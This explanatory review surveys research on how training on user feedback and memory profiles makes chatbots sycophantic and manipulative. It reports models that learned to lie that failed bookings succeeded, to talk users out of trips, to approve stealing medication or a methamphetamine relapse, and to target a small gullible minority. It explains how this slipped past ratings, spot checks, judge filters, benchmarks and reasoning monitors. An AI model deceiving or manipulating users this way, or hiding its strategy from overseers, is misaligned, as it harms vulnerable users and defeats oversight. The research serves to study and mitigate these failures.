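Each round began with the model answering simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model never saw the same one twice. Another language model then rated each answer from 1 to 10 as the user would. In three of the four settings, this rater was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the rater gave it, so a rater split evenly between 6 and 7 gave a score of 6.5.

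Language models tended to give feedback more often than people do, so the researchers ranked the conversations by score and gave the top sixteenth a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. In a batch of 160 conversations, 10 get a thumbs-up, 10 get a thumbs-down, and the other 140 are not used in training.

The model then learned from these labels through Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference optimisation that needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer, not a pair of answers to compare. Let r be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, and let z be the average drift from the starting model. KTO tries to raise

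logistic(β × (r − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up

logistic(β × (z − r)) for an answer with a thumbs-down

Training makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so training changes an answer's probability less once that probability has already moved far in the intended direction. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

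KTO itself probably did not cause the results, because the researchers got similar ones with a simpler method that only imitates the highest-rated conversations. That method learned more slowly and less reliably.

### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy-style setting, users described a habit such as gambling, smoking or overspending and wanted approval to continue, and the model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist, was considering taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

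In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Hidden failures also misled the simulated airline customers who thanked an agent for tasks it had not completed, but in the booking setting the model learned to hide the failure.

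Users in the advice setting were undecided about doing something risky for the first time, such as gambling online or skipping their medication. GPT-4o-mini estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to do it. Users who went ahead then reported a good experience, which tended to raise their rating of the model's next answer. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

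The political setting is the clearest case of bias reinforcement. The simulated users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and the model had to infer their views from their questions. It agreed with them often before training and more often afterwards, even when their views were extreme. The researchers did not measure output diversity.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some of its advice to undecided users. Training with KTO produced harmful strategies by reinforcing small differences between ordinary answers, without any special method of searching for such strategies. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one small model.

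### Targeting 2% of users

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful or false answers. That assumption is reasonable for hidden booking errors, but not for therapy, where many people would value an honest warning. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. They call users "gameable" if a model can get good ratings from them through harmful behavior. In the overspending conversations, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

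The model also received notes about each user, much like the user profile in a commercial chatbot. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why this is the best strategy for a model trained on ratings. Suppose gameable users rate a safe answer 3 out of 10 and a harmful one 9, while other users rate a safe answer 7 and a harmful one 2.

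| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone safe answers | 6.92 |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 2.14 |
| Gives harmful answers only to the gameable 2% | 7.04 |

The 98% cannot outvote the 2%, because their low ratings for harmful answers never count against a model that gives them safe ones.

The model can also learn to target users from a cue that doesn't describe a weakness. In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

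Other variations removed the notes. When the two kinds of user wrote similar opening messages, the model struggled to tell them apart after one message but could do so after two. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with users who never rewarded harmful answers.

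In these variations, half of the users were gameable, which makes weak cues much more useful. In the invented example, a harmful answer gains 6 points with a gameable user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected score only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. When half the users are gameable, the chance is above 45% even without a cue. When 2% are, a cue must be about 41 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the chance to 45%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can target a tiny minority when the notes identify them, but not that it could do so from subtle hints in a conversation.

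### Why ratings and spot checks miss it

In the example, targeting raises the average rating from 6.92 to 7.04. A developer running an A/B test would see a small improvement and release the model. Ratings from 98% of users would not change, and complaints would probably fall, because the users getting harmful answers prefer them to the safe ones.

Reading a sample of conversations works better, but the sample has to be large and drawn from the right kind of conversation. If 2% of therapy-style conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 20 of them has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who reads 100 has only a 13% chance. But if therapy-style conversations make up only 5% of a general chatbot's traffic, the harmful ones are one in a thousand of all conversations, and a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A reviewer who did find one could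 easily take it for an isolated mistake.

Test prompts without user notes could miss the problem because they lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. Sending the same request with several sets of notes and comparing the answers would be more effective. Williams and colleagues did this with a simulated user, a man struggling with methamphetamine addiction. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose to get through the week at work. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse.

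### Remedies that helped and backfired

The researchers tried adding pairs of answers from two public safety datasets to every round of training, labelling the better answer in each pair positive and the worse one negative. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the examples covered other conversations, so the model could learn to answer those safely and still encourage a gambler who, according to the notes about him, trusted it.

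The other remedy was to have an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried simply asking it whether the answers were harmful, giving it a long list of principles, and using a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

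| Setting | Conversations that passed the filter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and politics | Much less harmful than the model's average answers | The model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases |
| Booking | Still often deceptive or manipulative | The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them |
| Advice to undecided users | Still often contained subtle encouragement | The judge missed answers that led users to take the risk |

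The booking result is the clearest example of a remedy backfiring. A user who is falsely told that a flight is booked will find out when no ticket arrives, but one who is talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking system failed. The judge detected outright lies but missed many of the gentler attempts to put users off, even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception.

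Filtering had this effect because it changed which answers the model could learn from but not what users liked. Users still gave low ratings to answers that mentioned errors, so once the filter had removed the lies, training favoured the next most popular answers that the judge accepted. A better judge would let fewer such answers through, but the developer would then be relying on the judge to define good behaviour, and users' ratings would only determine which of the allowed answers the model learned to give.

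### Standard tests that showed no change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained with only gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved some models' scores on these tests but did not make their advice to gameable users safer, which could give a developer false confidence.

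The tests cover situations quite different from the therapy setting. One sycophancy test uses quiz questions, some with a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, sometimes after saying that they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences and its output is checked for offensive language, but the harmful advice in the therapy setting was usually warm and polite. None of the tests includes an anxious person who wants permission to gamble.

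The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics within each setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained to give advice to undecided users also lied consistently about bookings. The tests could therefore, in principle, have detected the behaviour.

Newer tests come closer to measuring the effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured the model's use of manipulative tactics, changes in participants' beliefs, and changes in their decisions when something real was at stake. Such a test could detect an advisor that leaves out risks, but it could miss a model that manipulates only 2% of users unless it included enough of those users and gave the model the cues that identify them.

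### Are real users like this?

Williams and colleagues give four reasons to expect at least some real feedback to reward bad answers. People like answers that support their views, which fits OpenAI's experience with thumbs ratings. They often rate an answer before its harm appears. They may not see what the chatbot did, as with the failed bookings. And some may deliberately reward harmful answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an ordinary user's strategic ratings could change a model's answers for other people.

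These reasons make it likely that gameable feedback exists, but they don't show how common it is or how strongly it favours harmful answers. The experiment can't show this either, because the researchers built the preferences into the simulated users. They instructed the rater that gameable users wanted approval for their harmful habit, that booking users disliked errors, and that political users preferred answers that matched their ideology. Real people are less consistent. Someone who wants to hear that another cigarette is fine may also respect a chatbot that disagrees.

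Some details made exploitation easier than it would be in a product. The booking model was told in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. In the advice setting, risky choices led to good experiences, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

Converting scores into thumbs by rank may also have given the gameable minority extra influence. If the researchers ranked all the therapy conversations together, and gameable users gave the highest scores when they got what they wanted, that 2% could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up labels, which went to the top 6.25% of conversations. Something similar could happen in a product if people who badly want approval press thumbs-up more often than others, but the simulation doesn't show that they do.

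Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what could happen in plausible conditions, not how often it happens, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough. This is a fair defence of their main conclusion. They also cite a study with human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. The study is useful evidence that real people can be fooled this way, though the evaluators were not ordinary users and the stakes were lower.

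Another objection is that companies such as OpenAI and Meta combine user ratings with other rewards. Suppose user ratings have 20% of the weight and a safety reward has 80%. If a gameable user rates the harmful answer 6 points higher and the safety reward scores it 3 points lower, the safe answer gets the higher total reward, because 0.8 × 3 is more than 0.2 × 6. But if the safety reward scores both answers equally, the harmful one gets the higher total however little weight user ratings have. Mixed rewards would therefore probably stop a model from recommending methamphetamine, but might not stop it from gently talking someone out of a booking.

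The other rewards also have to apply to the same answers. In Meta's experiment with hearts they did not, and the safety data added in the simulation had the same weakness.

Nie and colleagues report further safeguards in one product, Meta's character chatbots. Updates had to pass automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, and the live system automatically rejected unsafe answers. These checks would probably catch the worst therapy answers, but the team judged success mainly by averages over all users, which would reveal little about a small group getting worse advice.

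### Larger models and hidden preferences

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied the problem in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. They trained it on simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The model was rewarded for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users answers that met reasonable standards.

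The model learned to agree with trusting users and correct sceptical ones. Its written reasoning rarely included the reason for this difference, so a developer monitoring it would often have missed the strategy. Williams and colleagues had found a related problem in their therapy model. When they asked it to reason before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

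Biddulph and Carroll also left the model's weights unchanged and had a stronger model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to increase the reward. The resulting instructions usually described the harmful strategy in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the harmful agreement and improved the answers by the reasonable standards. This is a promising way to find out what a reward encourages before training on it. However, they made the task easier by explicitly asking the rewriting model to look for exploits in most runs, and by telling the editing model which behaviour to remove. They also built the reward for agreeing into the experiment, so it confirms that a larger model can learn targeting but doesn't show how real users rate answers.

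A model can target certain users only if it can tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it usually can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be an empathetic listener, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model usually could not identify them. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%.

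They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. The original model told 34% of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, and didn't rise when there were no such users. The model still distinguished between posters who were at fault and those who weren't at least as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both groups.

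Asking for honesty gave users no measurable protection. In runs where a quarter or half of users wanted validation, the share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared rose by 13 percentage points among those who made no request and by 11 among those who asked it to say directly if they were wrong. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly reserved its leniency for people who asked for validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

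Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a very small minority of validation-seeking users would do limited harm. If the same trend holds at low shares, 2% of such users would raise wrongful approval by less than one point when the model cannot identify them. This is a rough estimate, because the smallest nonzero share they tested was 12%. The result also suggests that user profiles could increase the harm to gameable users while reducing it for everyone else, because profiles help the model tell the two groups apart.

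Standard tests missed this change too. Scores on a public sycophancy test mostly stayed within about four points of the original model's, while the same training raised wrongful approval by 6 to 25 points. The researchers detected the problem because they knew who was at fault and compared the two groups of posters. They also found that five of six publicly released empathetic models were more likely than their original versions to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty, although these models also differed from the originals in other ways.

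Both 2026 experiments used simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues state that the effect on real users is untested. But their validation-seeking users came from an existing training set, and their 24.6% share of the users in that set was enough to produce the effect. Developers who train on simulated users should therefore check what those users reward before training begins.

Fixing the reward afterwards may be harder. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. They propose the smallest change to the result of the usual training that would keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Zhang and colleagues tried different penalties of their own design, which they don't recommend because the results varied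 too much from run to run.

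## Memory and profiles: answers that adapt to one person's views

Most chatbots can now remember details about a user from one conversation to the next. Each reaction has far more influence on that user's own profile than on training that pools feedback from many users. The chatbot may learn which writing style the person prefers and also which opinions they like to hear.

### Taste and opinion

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether cracking their knuckles causes arthritis. One likes one-line answers and has often said that it does. The other likes long answers with references and thinks it's a myth. A chatbot that adapts to their tastes gives them answers of different lengths. If it also adapts to their opinions, it tells one of them yes and the other no, so one of them gets a false answer.

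This suggests testing whether a factual question gets the same answer whoever asks it, as it should. As in Williams and colleagues' comparison of user notes, a developer can check whether the claims change with the profile, ignoring length, tone and format. The test needs questions whose correct answers don't depend on the asker. "Is ibuprofen safe for me?" is unsuitable because the answer should change if the profile mentions blood thinners, which is a fact about the person and not an opinion.

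*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a version of this test in which the user takes opposite sides on the same topic, with 20 trials for each statement. With a "casual friend" prompt, the model agreed with cat lovers in 100% of trials and dog lovers in 95%, which is insincere but harmless. On evolution, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. But on a factual claim about sugar, it agreed with one side in 90% of trials and with the other in 74%, so it failed the test.

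On political or moral questions, a reasonable standard is that both users get the same facts and the main arguments on each side, even if each answer starts from what that user cares about.

Taste and opinion can also overlap, so a profile that records only style preferences can still affect what a user learns. For example, a model may leave out a warning because the user prefers short answers, or a criticism because the user prefers encouragement.

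### Five rounds of approval

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers on a disputed subject, and half of them agree with the user. The user approves 70% of the agreeing answers and 40% of the others, so the system saves 35 that agree and 20 that disagree as examples. If the next batch has the same mix as the saved answers, 64% of it will agree with the user.

Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75:

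odds after n rounds = starting odds × 1.75ⁿ

The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 50% to 64%, 75%, 84%, 90% and then 94% over five rounds. The user never asked for more agreement, and approved many answers that disagreed.

The example assumes that the approval rates stay constant, that only approval counts, and that each round starts from the mix the previous round produced. The last assumption matters most, because if the system reweighted the original even mix every round, agreement would stay at 64%. In the earlier training formula, with the logarithm of the approval rate as the reward, one round corresponds to a β of 1 and five rounds to a β of 0.2. It is doubtful that approval rates would stay constant. Someone who hears little except agreement might get bored with it, which would slow the process, or might start to find any disagreement irritating, which would speed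 it up.

Suppose the user is wrong, so the answers that disagree with them are the accurate ones. The system could base a fixed share of the score on accuracy, with 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. Or it could make one answer in five disagree with the user, regardless of what they approve.

| How the system chooses its next answers | Agreement after one round | After five rounds |
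|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 64% | 94% |
| 90% approval, 10% accuracy | 58% | 83% |
| 70% approval, 30% accuracy | 46% | 30% |
| 70% approval, 30% accuracy, but the accuracy check misses the error | 58% | 82% |
| Approval only, with one answer in five always disagreeing | 51% | 75% |

Agreement stops growing only if accuracy gets at least about 23% of the weight. A smaller weight just slows the growth. If the accuracy check cannot detect an error, user approval still determines which kind of answer becomes more common, as it would if a safety reward missed the harm. The same happens on questions of opinion, where neither answer is inaccurate.

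Reserving some answers for disagreement works without any check, and in this example it keeps agreement below 80%. But it also contradicts users who are right. Someone who correctly believes the Earth is round would be told otherwise in one answer out of five. A quota of opposing answers therefore makes sense only for questions on which informed people disagree.

### How much people reward agreement

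The approval rates of 70% and 40% are invented, and real preferences for agreement seem weaker on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, and the two were graded equally agreeable in the rest.

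Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer at odds of about 1.43 to 1. With that ratio instead of 1.75, agreement in the example would still reach 86% after five rounds. In Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators from five countries, the odds were only about 1.10 to 1, and agreement would reach 62%.

Some of this preference is sensible, because users are often right. The Meta researchers found that people often favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. These figures are averages over many people, but a profile adapts to one person, so those who most want agreement would get it fastest.

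Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rate flattering answers and how those answers affect their judgment. In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the person whose role they took, then read an answer that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

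| Effect of answers that took the person's side (7-point scales) | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again, but these answers also made them less likely to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

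The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved of what the person had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral answers as support. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, and all the participants were in the United States. The results explain why a system that learns from one person's approval would drift towards flattery, but the chatbots in the experiments did not adapt to anyone.

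A friendlier, more human style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. The chatbot's endorsement changed their judgment regardless of its tone. This supports separating a user's tastes from their opinions, because it suggests that a chatbot can be warm without causing this particular harm. But such a chatbot is difficult to train. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

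People may also reward agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

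Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the results suggest that approval may stop rising once a chatbot is as agreeable as current models are. If so, the five-round example overstates what happens in the later rounds. The results also suggest that making a chatbot more accurate would lower its ratings.

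### What profiles do to a model's answers

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's chats, and with a short profile that a language model had extracted from those chats. The table shows the share of answers that did not suggest the person asking had done anything wrong.

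| Model | No history | Change with the chats | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The effects are large for three of the models, but part of the increase had little to do with the person. Adding unrelated, computer-generated chats also made three models 5 to 15 points more agreeable. For the two models the researchers could check, agreement did not depend on how well the model had understood the student's personality. The prompt that contained the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction may have mattered more than the details about the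 student.

Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a possible government policy on subjects such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Having the chat history made no overall difference. But when the model could infer a student's views very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it could infer nothing. This adaptation was fairly small, and most of the students had probably never asked for it.

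Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the failure rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The claims were written to make a model likely to agree with that particular user, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Even without a profile, the models failed more often when users gave signs of not wanting disagreement (34%) than when they seemed open to it (14%).

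Memory software can make the problem worse by storing the wrong part of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They later asked the model a question that someone with that misconception would get wrong. They used only questions the model answered correctly without any history, and measured how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer.

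| What GPT-5.2 had from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes made by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes made by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes made by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The three memory systems reduce a long conversation to a few short notes. Bensal and colleagues think the notes often keep the user's claim and leave out the correction that followed. When the chatbot pushed back against the user's claim in the earlier conversation instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions barely fell, from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to keep more of the chatbot's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. These results fit OpenAI's remark that memory had sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse.

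Following the user is less obviously a mistake on moral questions, because someone could defend it as respect for the user's values. That defense is weaker here because the questions came from a dataset that leaves out controversial norms, so most people would agree on the answers. The small effect on science questions is reassuring, at least for GPT-5.2.

*PersistBench* (2026) is a benchmark of questions whose answers should not depend on what the user believes. Most models still endorsed beliefs stored in memory nearly every time, with average failure rates of 93% on ideological questions and 99% on financial ones. Failures were much less common when the researchers turned memory off.

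### Questions that already lean one way

Even if a chatbot treats everyone alike, people can steer it towards their own views through what they ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a disputed subject, such as cancelling student debt, using either web search or a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. On average, the share of a person's queries that leaned towards their own view exceeded the share that leaned against it by 1.5 percentage points with web search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot.

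People typed keywords into the search engine but wrote the chatbot full sentences, which left more room for opinion. One-sided questions tend to get one-sided answers, even from a neutral system. The participants' opinions did not change measurably during the short session, but afterwards, those who had used the chatbot agreed more strongly with an article that supported their view than with one that opposed it.

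In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot biased towards their view and others one biased against it. The lean in people's queries rose to 43 points with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 16 with the neutral one. The researchers reused the chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group instead of assigning everyone afresh, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, although they did notice when a chatbot was biased against their view.

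A system with memory may store those questions and use them as evidence of what the person wants. Ratings could add to the effect. Participants gave slightly more thumbs-up to text on their own side (0.29 per person, against 0.21 for text on the other side), but they also gave it more thumbs-down. They may have given it more of both because they saw more of it.

Profiles can also lead models to leave out useful options when no belief is involved. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a profile or stored memories consistently reduced the share of useful options that models offered. The models left out different options for different groups of users, in ways that amplified social stereotypes. Someone who asks for career ideas might never learn that the model left out a suitable job.

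### The case for personalisation

Supporters of personalisation point out that an answer that is the same for everyone still reflects somebody's values, usually those of the developer and the annotators. In the Meta survey of five countries, for example, almost all the models leaned more secular and individualist than the average person. On this view, a chatbot that remembers a grieving user's faith treats that person with respect, and deciding for users which values their assistant should have imposes more on them than letting them choose.

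Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, also list more practical reasons for personalisation. It can help a tutor fit a lesson to a student, make technology more accessible, and adapt as people's preferences change. Personalisation can also improve accuracy. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations, when the user was right and the model had been wrong, stored notes led the model to correct itself in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and about 40% on scientific ones.

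The argument about values is strong, and it is compatible with the test of giving everyone the same factual answer. A chatbot can discuss grief in religious terms with one person and secular terms with another while telling both the same thing about a medicine. But the argument doesn't justify learning values from approval. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. A chatbot that respected that stated value would sometimes have to give answers the same people rate poorly.

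There is less evidence that profiles give people better help. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some had one with a profile based on a long survey, and the rest had neither. People noticed the personalisation but did not find that it made the chatbot more useful or competent. In *PRISM-X*, participants even preferred the ordinary model to one with a written description of them in its prompt. Both results could change with better methods, and five days may be too short for memory to become useful.

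The trial is also mildly reassuring about the risks. People with a personalised chatbot did not feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task. At first they were less inclined to take its advice. But the researchers did not test whether the chatbot agreed with people more often or whether people's views hardened, so the trial does not settle the question of bias.

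### Safeguards and how well they work

The most direct safeguard is to let profiles affect style but not claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. Their results suggest this would cut unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points, and by much more for the most sensitive models. But a style-only profile is not enough if the model can still read old chats. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately from their everyday questions.

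A system also has to recognise which questions are factual. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a method, FPPS, that examines a model's internal activity to estimate whether personalisation is distorting a factual answer, and intervenes if it is. The method restored factual accuracy while keeping the personalised answers that were correct. In the same paper, learners simulated by a language model picked up less accurate knowledge from a personalised model than from an ordinary one. Whether human learners would be affected as much is unknown.

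Another approach is to let users see and edit what the system has stored. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that rewrote a user's claim as a note to guide themselves, then applied it to unrelated tasks. Editing the note or strongly instructing the agent not to save such claims reduced failures to the level seen within a single session. Either fix removes the lasting effect of the stored claim, but the agent's ordinary tendency to agree remains.

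Editing only helps if the user knows that something is wrong. A person who believes a false claim has no reason to delete it, and participants in the search experiment did not notice when a chatbot was biased in their favour. But when the user in the generated conversations admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate of wrong moral answers fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Jain and colleagues propose displaying the profile at the top of the chat, marking which details shaped each answer, and letting users turn personalisation down. These ideas are sensible but untested, and would help most with wrong or outdated details.

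A memory system can store better notes without any effort from the user. Bensal and colleagues changed one so that it also kept the chatbot's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange. Both changes reduced sycophancy substantially, and the system remained at least as good at recalling facts. A note that a user "believes X, but the evidence discussed was against it" is much safer than one that contains only X. Of the safeguards tested here, this is the easiest to recommend, because it adds little overhead and doesn't make the memory less useful.

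Chatbots that present opposing views have had weaker results. When Sharma and colleagues gave people a chatbot biased against their view, the lean in their questions was 12 points, barely below the 16 with the neutral version. Their essays became more balanced, though the difference was only marginally statistically significant, and their opinions did not move. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who talked to the accurate version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary version to become less confident in their opinions, but no more likely to change them. That may be enough, since the aim is for people to know the other side's arguments rather than to adopt its views.

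Jain and colleagues suggest a gentler approach. A model that detects excessive agreement could offer an alternative view, or explain the case for both "yes" and "no" when a user asks whether they were wrong. The system should not then remember a thumbs-down on an opposing view as a preference, or it will learn to stop showing such views to the people who most dislike them.

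## Beliefs that pass from people to models and back

A chatbot's memory can feed a person's views back to them, and training can do something similar to a whole population. A model learns from many people, they change their minds a little after reading its answers, and the next version learns from what they now say. Users' ratings feed this loop, and so does the web, where about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that the loop narrows how people write, what views they hold and how they reason.

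Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make the stronger claim that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change. They call this lock-in, and support their claim with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real chat logs.

### How a group becomes sure of the wrong answer

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new measurement with a random error. The errors are independent and average out to zero, so anyone who relied only on their own measurements would eventually get the right answer.

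People also consult the language model, but not each other, and the model forms its estimate from theirs. Each belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence. Confidence adds up when someone combines independent evidence, but the evidence here is not independent. A user treats the model's answer as a second opinion, although it already includes the user's own earlier belief. The model likewise treats users' beliefs as independent evidence, although they include its earlier answers. Both therefore count old evidence again each time they update on each other's beliefs.

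Suppose there are N − 1 users. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂, where 0 means ignoring a belief and 1 means taking it at face value. One trip round the loop then multiplies the confidence already in it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this factor is below 1, each trip adds less than the one before, and the group's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new evidence soon hardly matters. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never reaches the true value. (The theorem as printed refers to each person's private average, which would reach the truth regardless, but the proof concerns the combined belief.) All 15 numerical runs with a factor of 1.1 settled on a wrong number.

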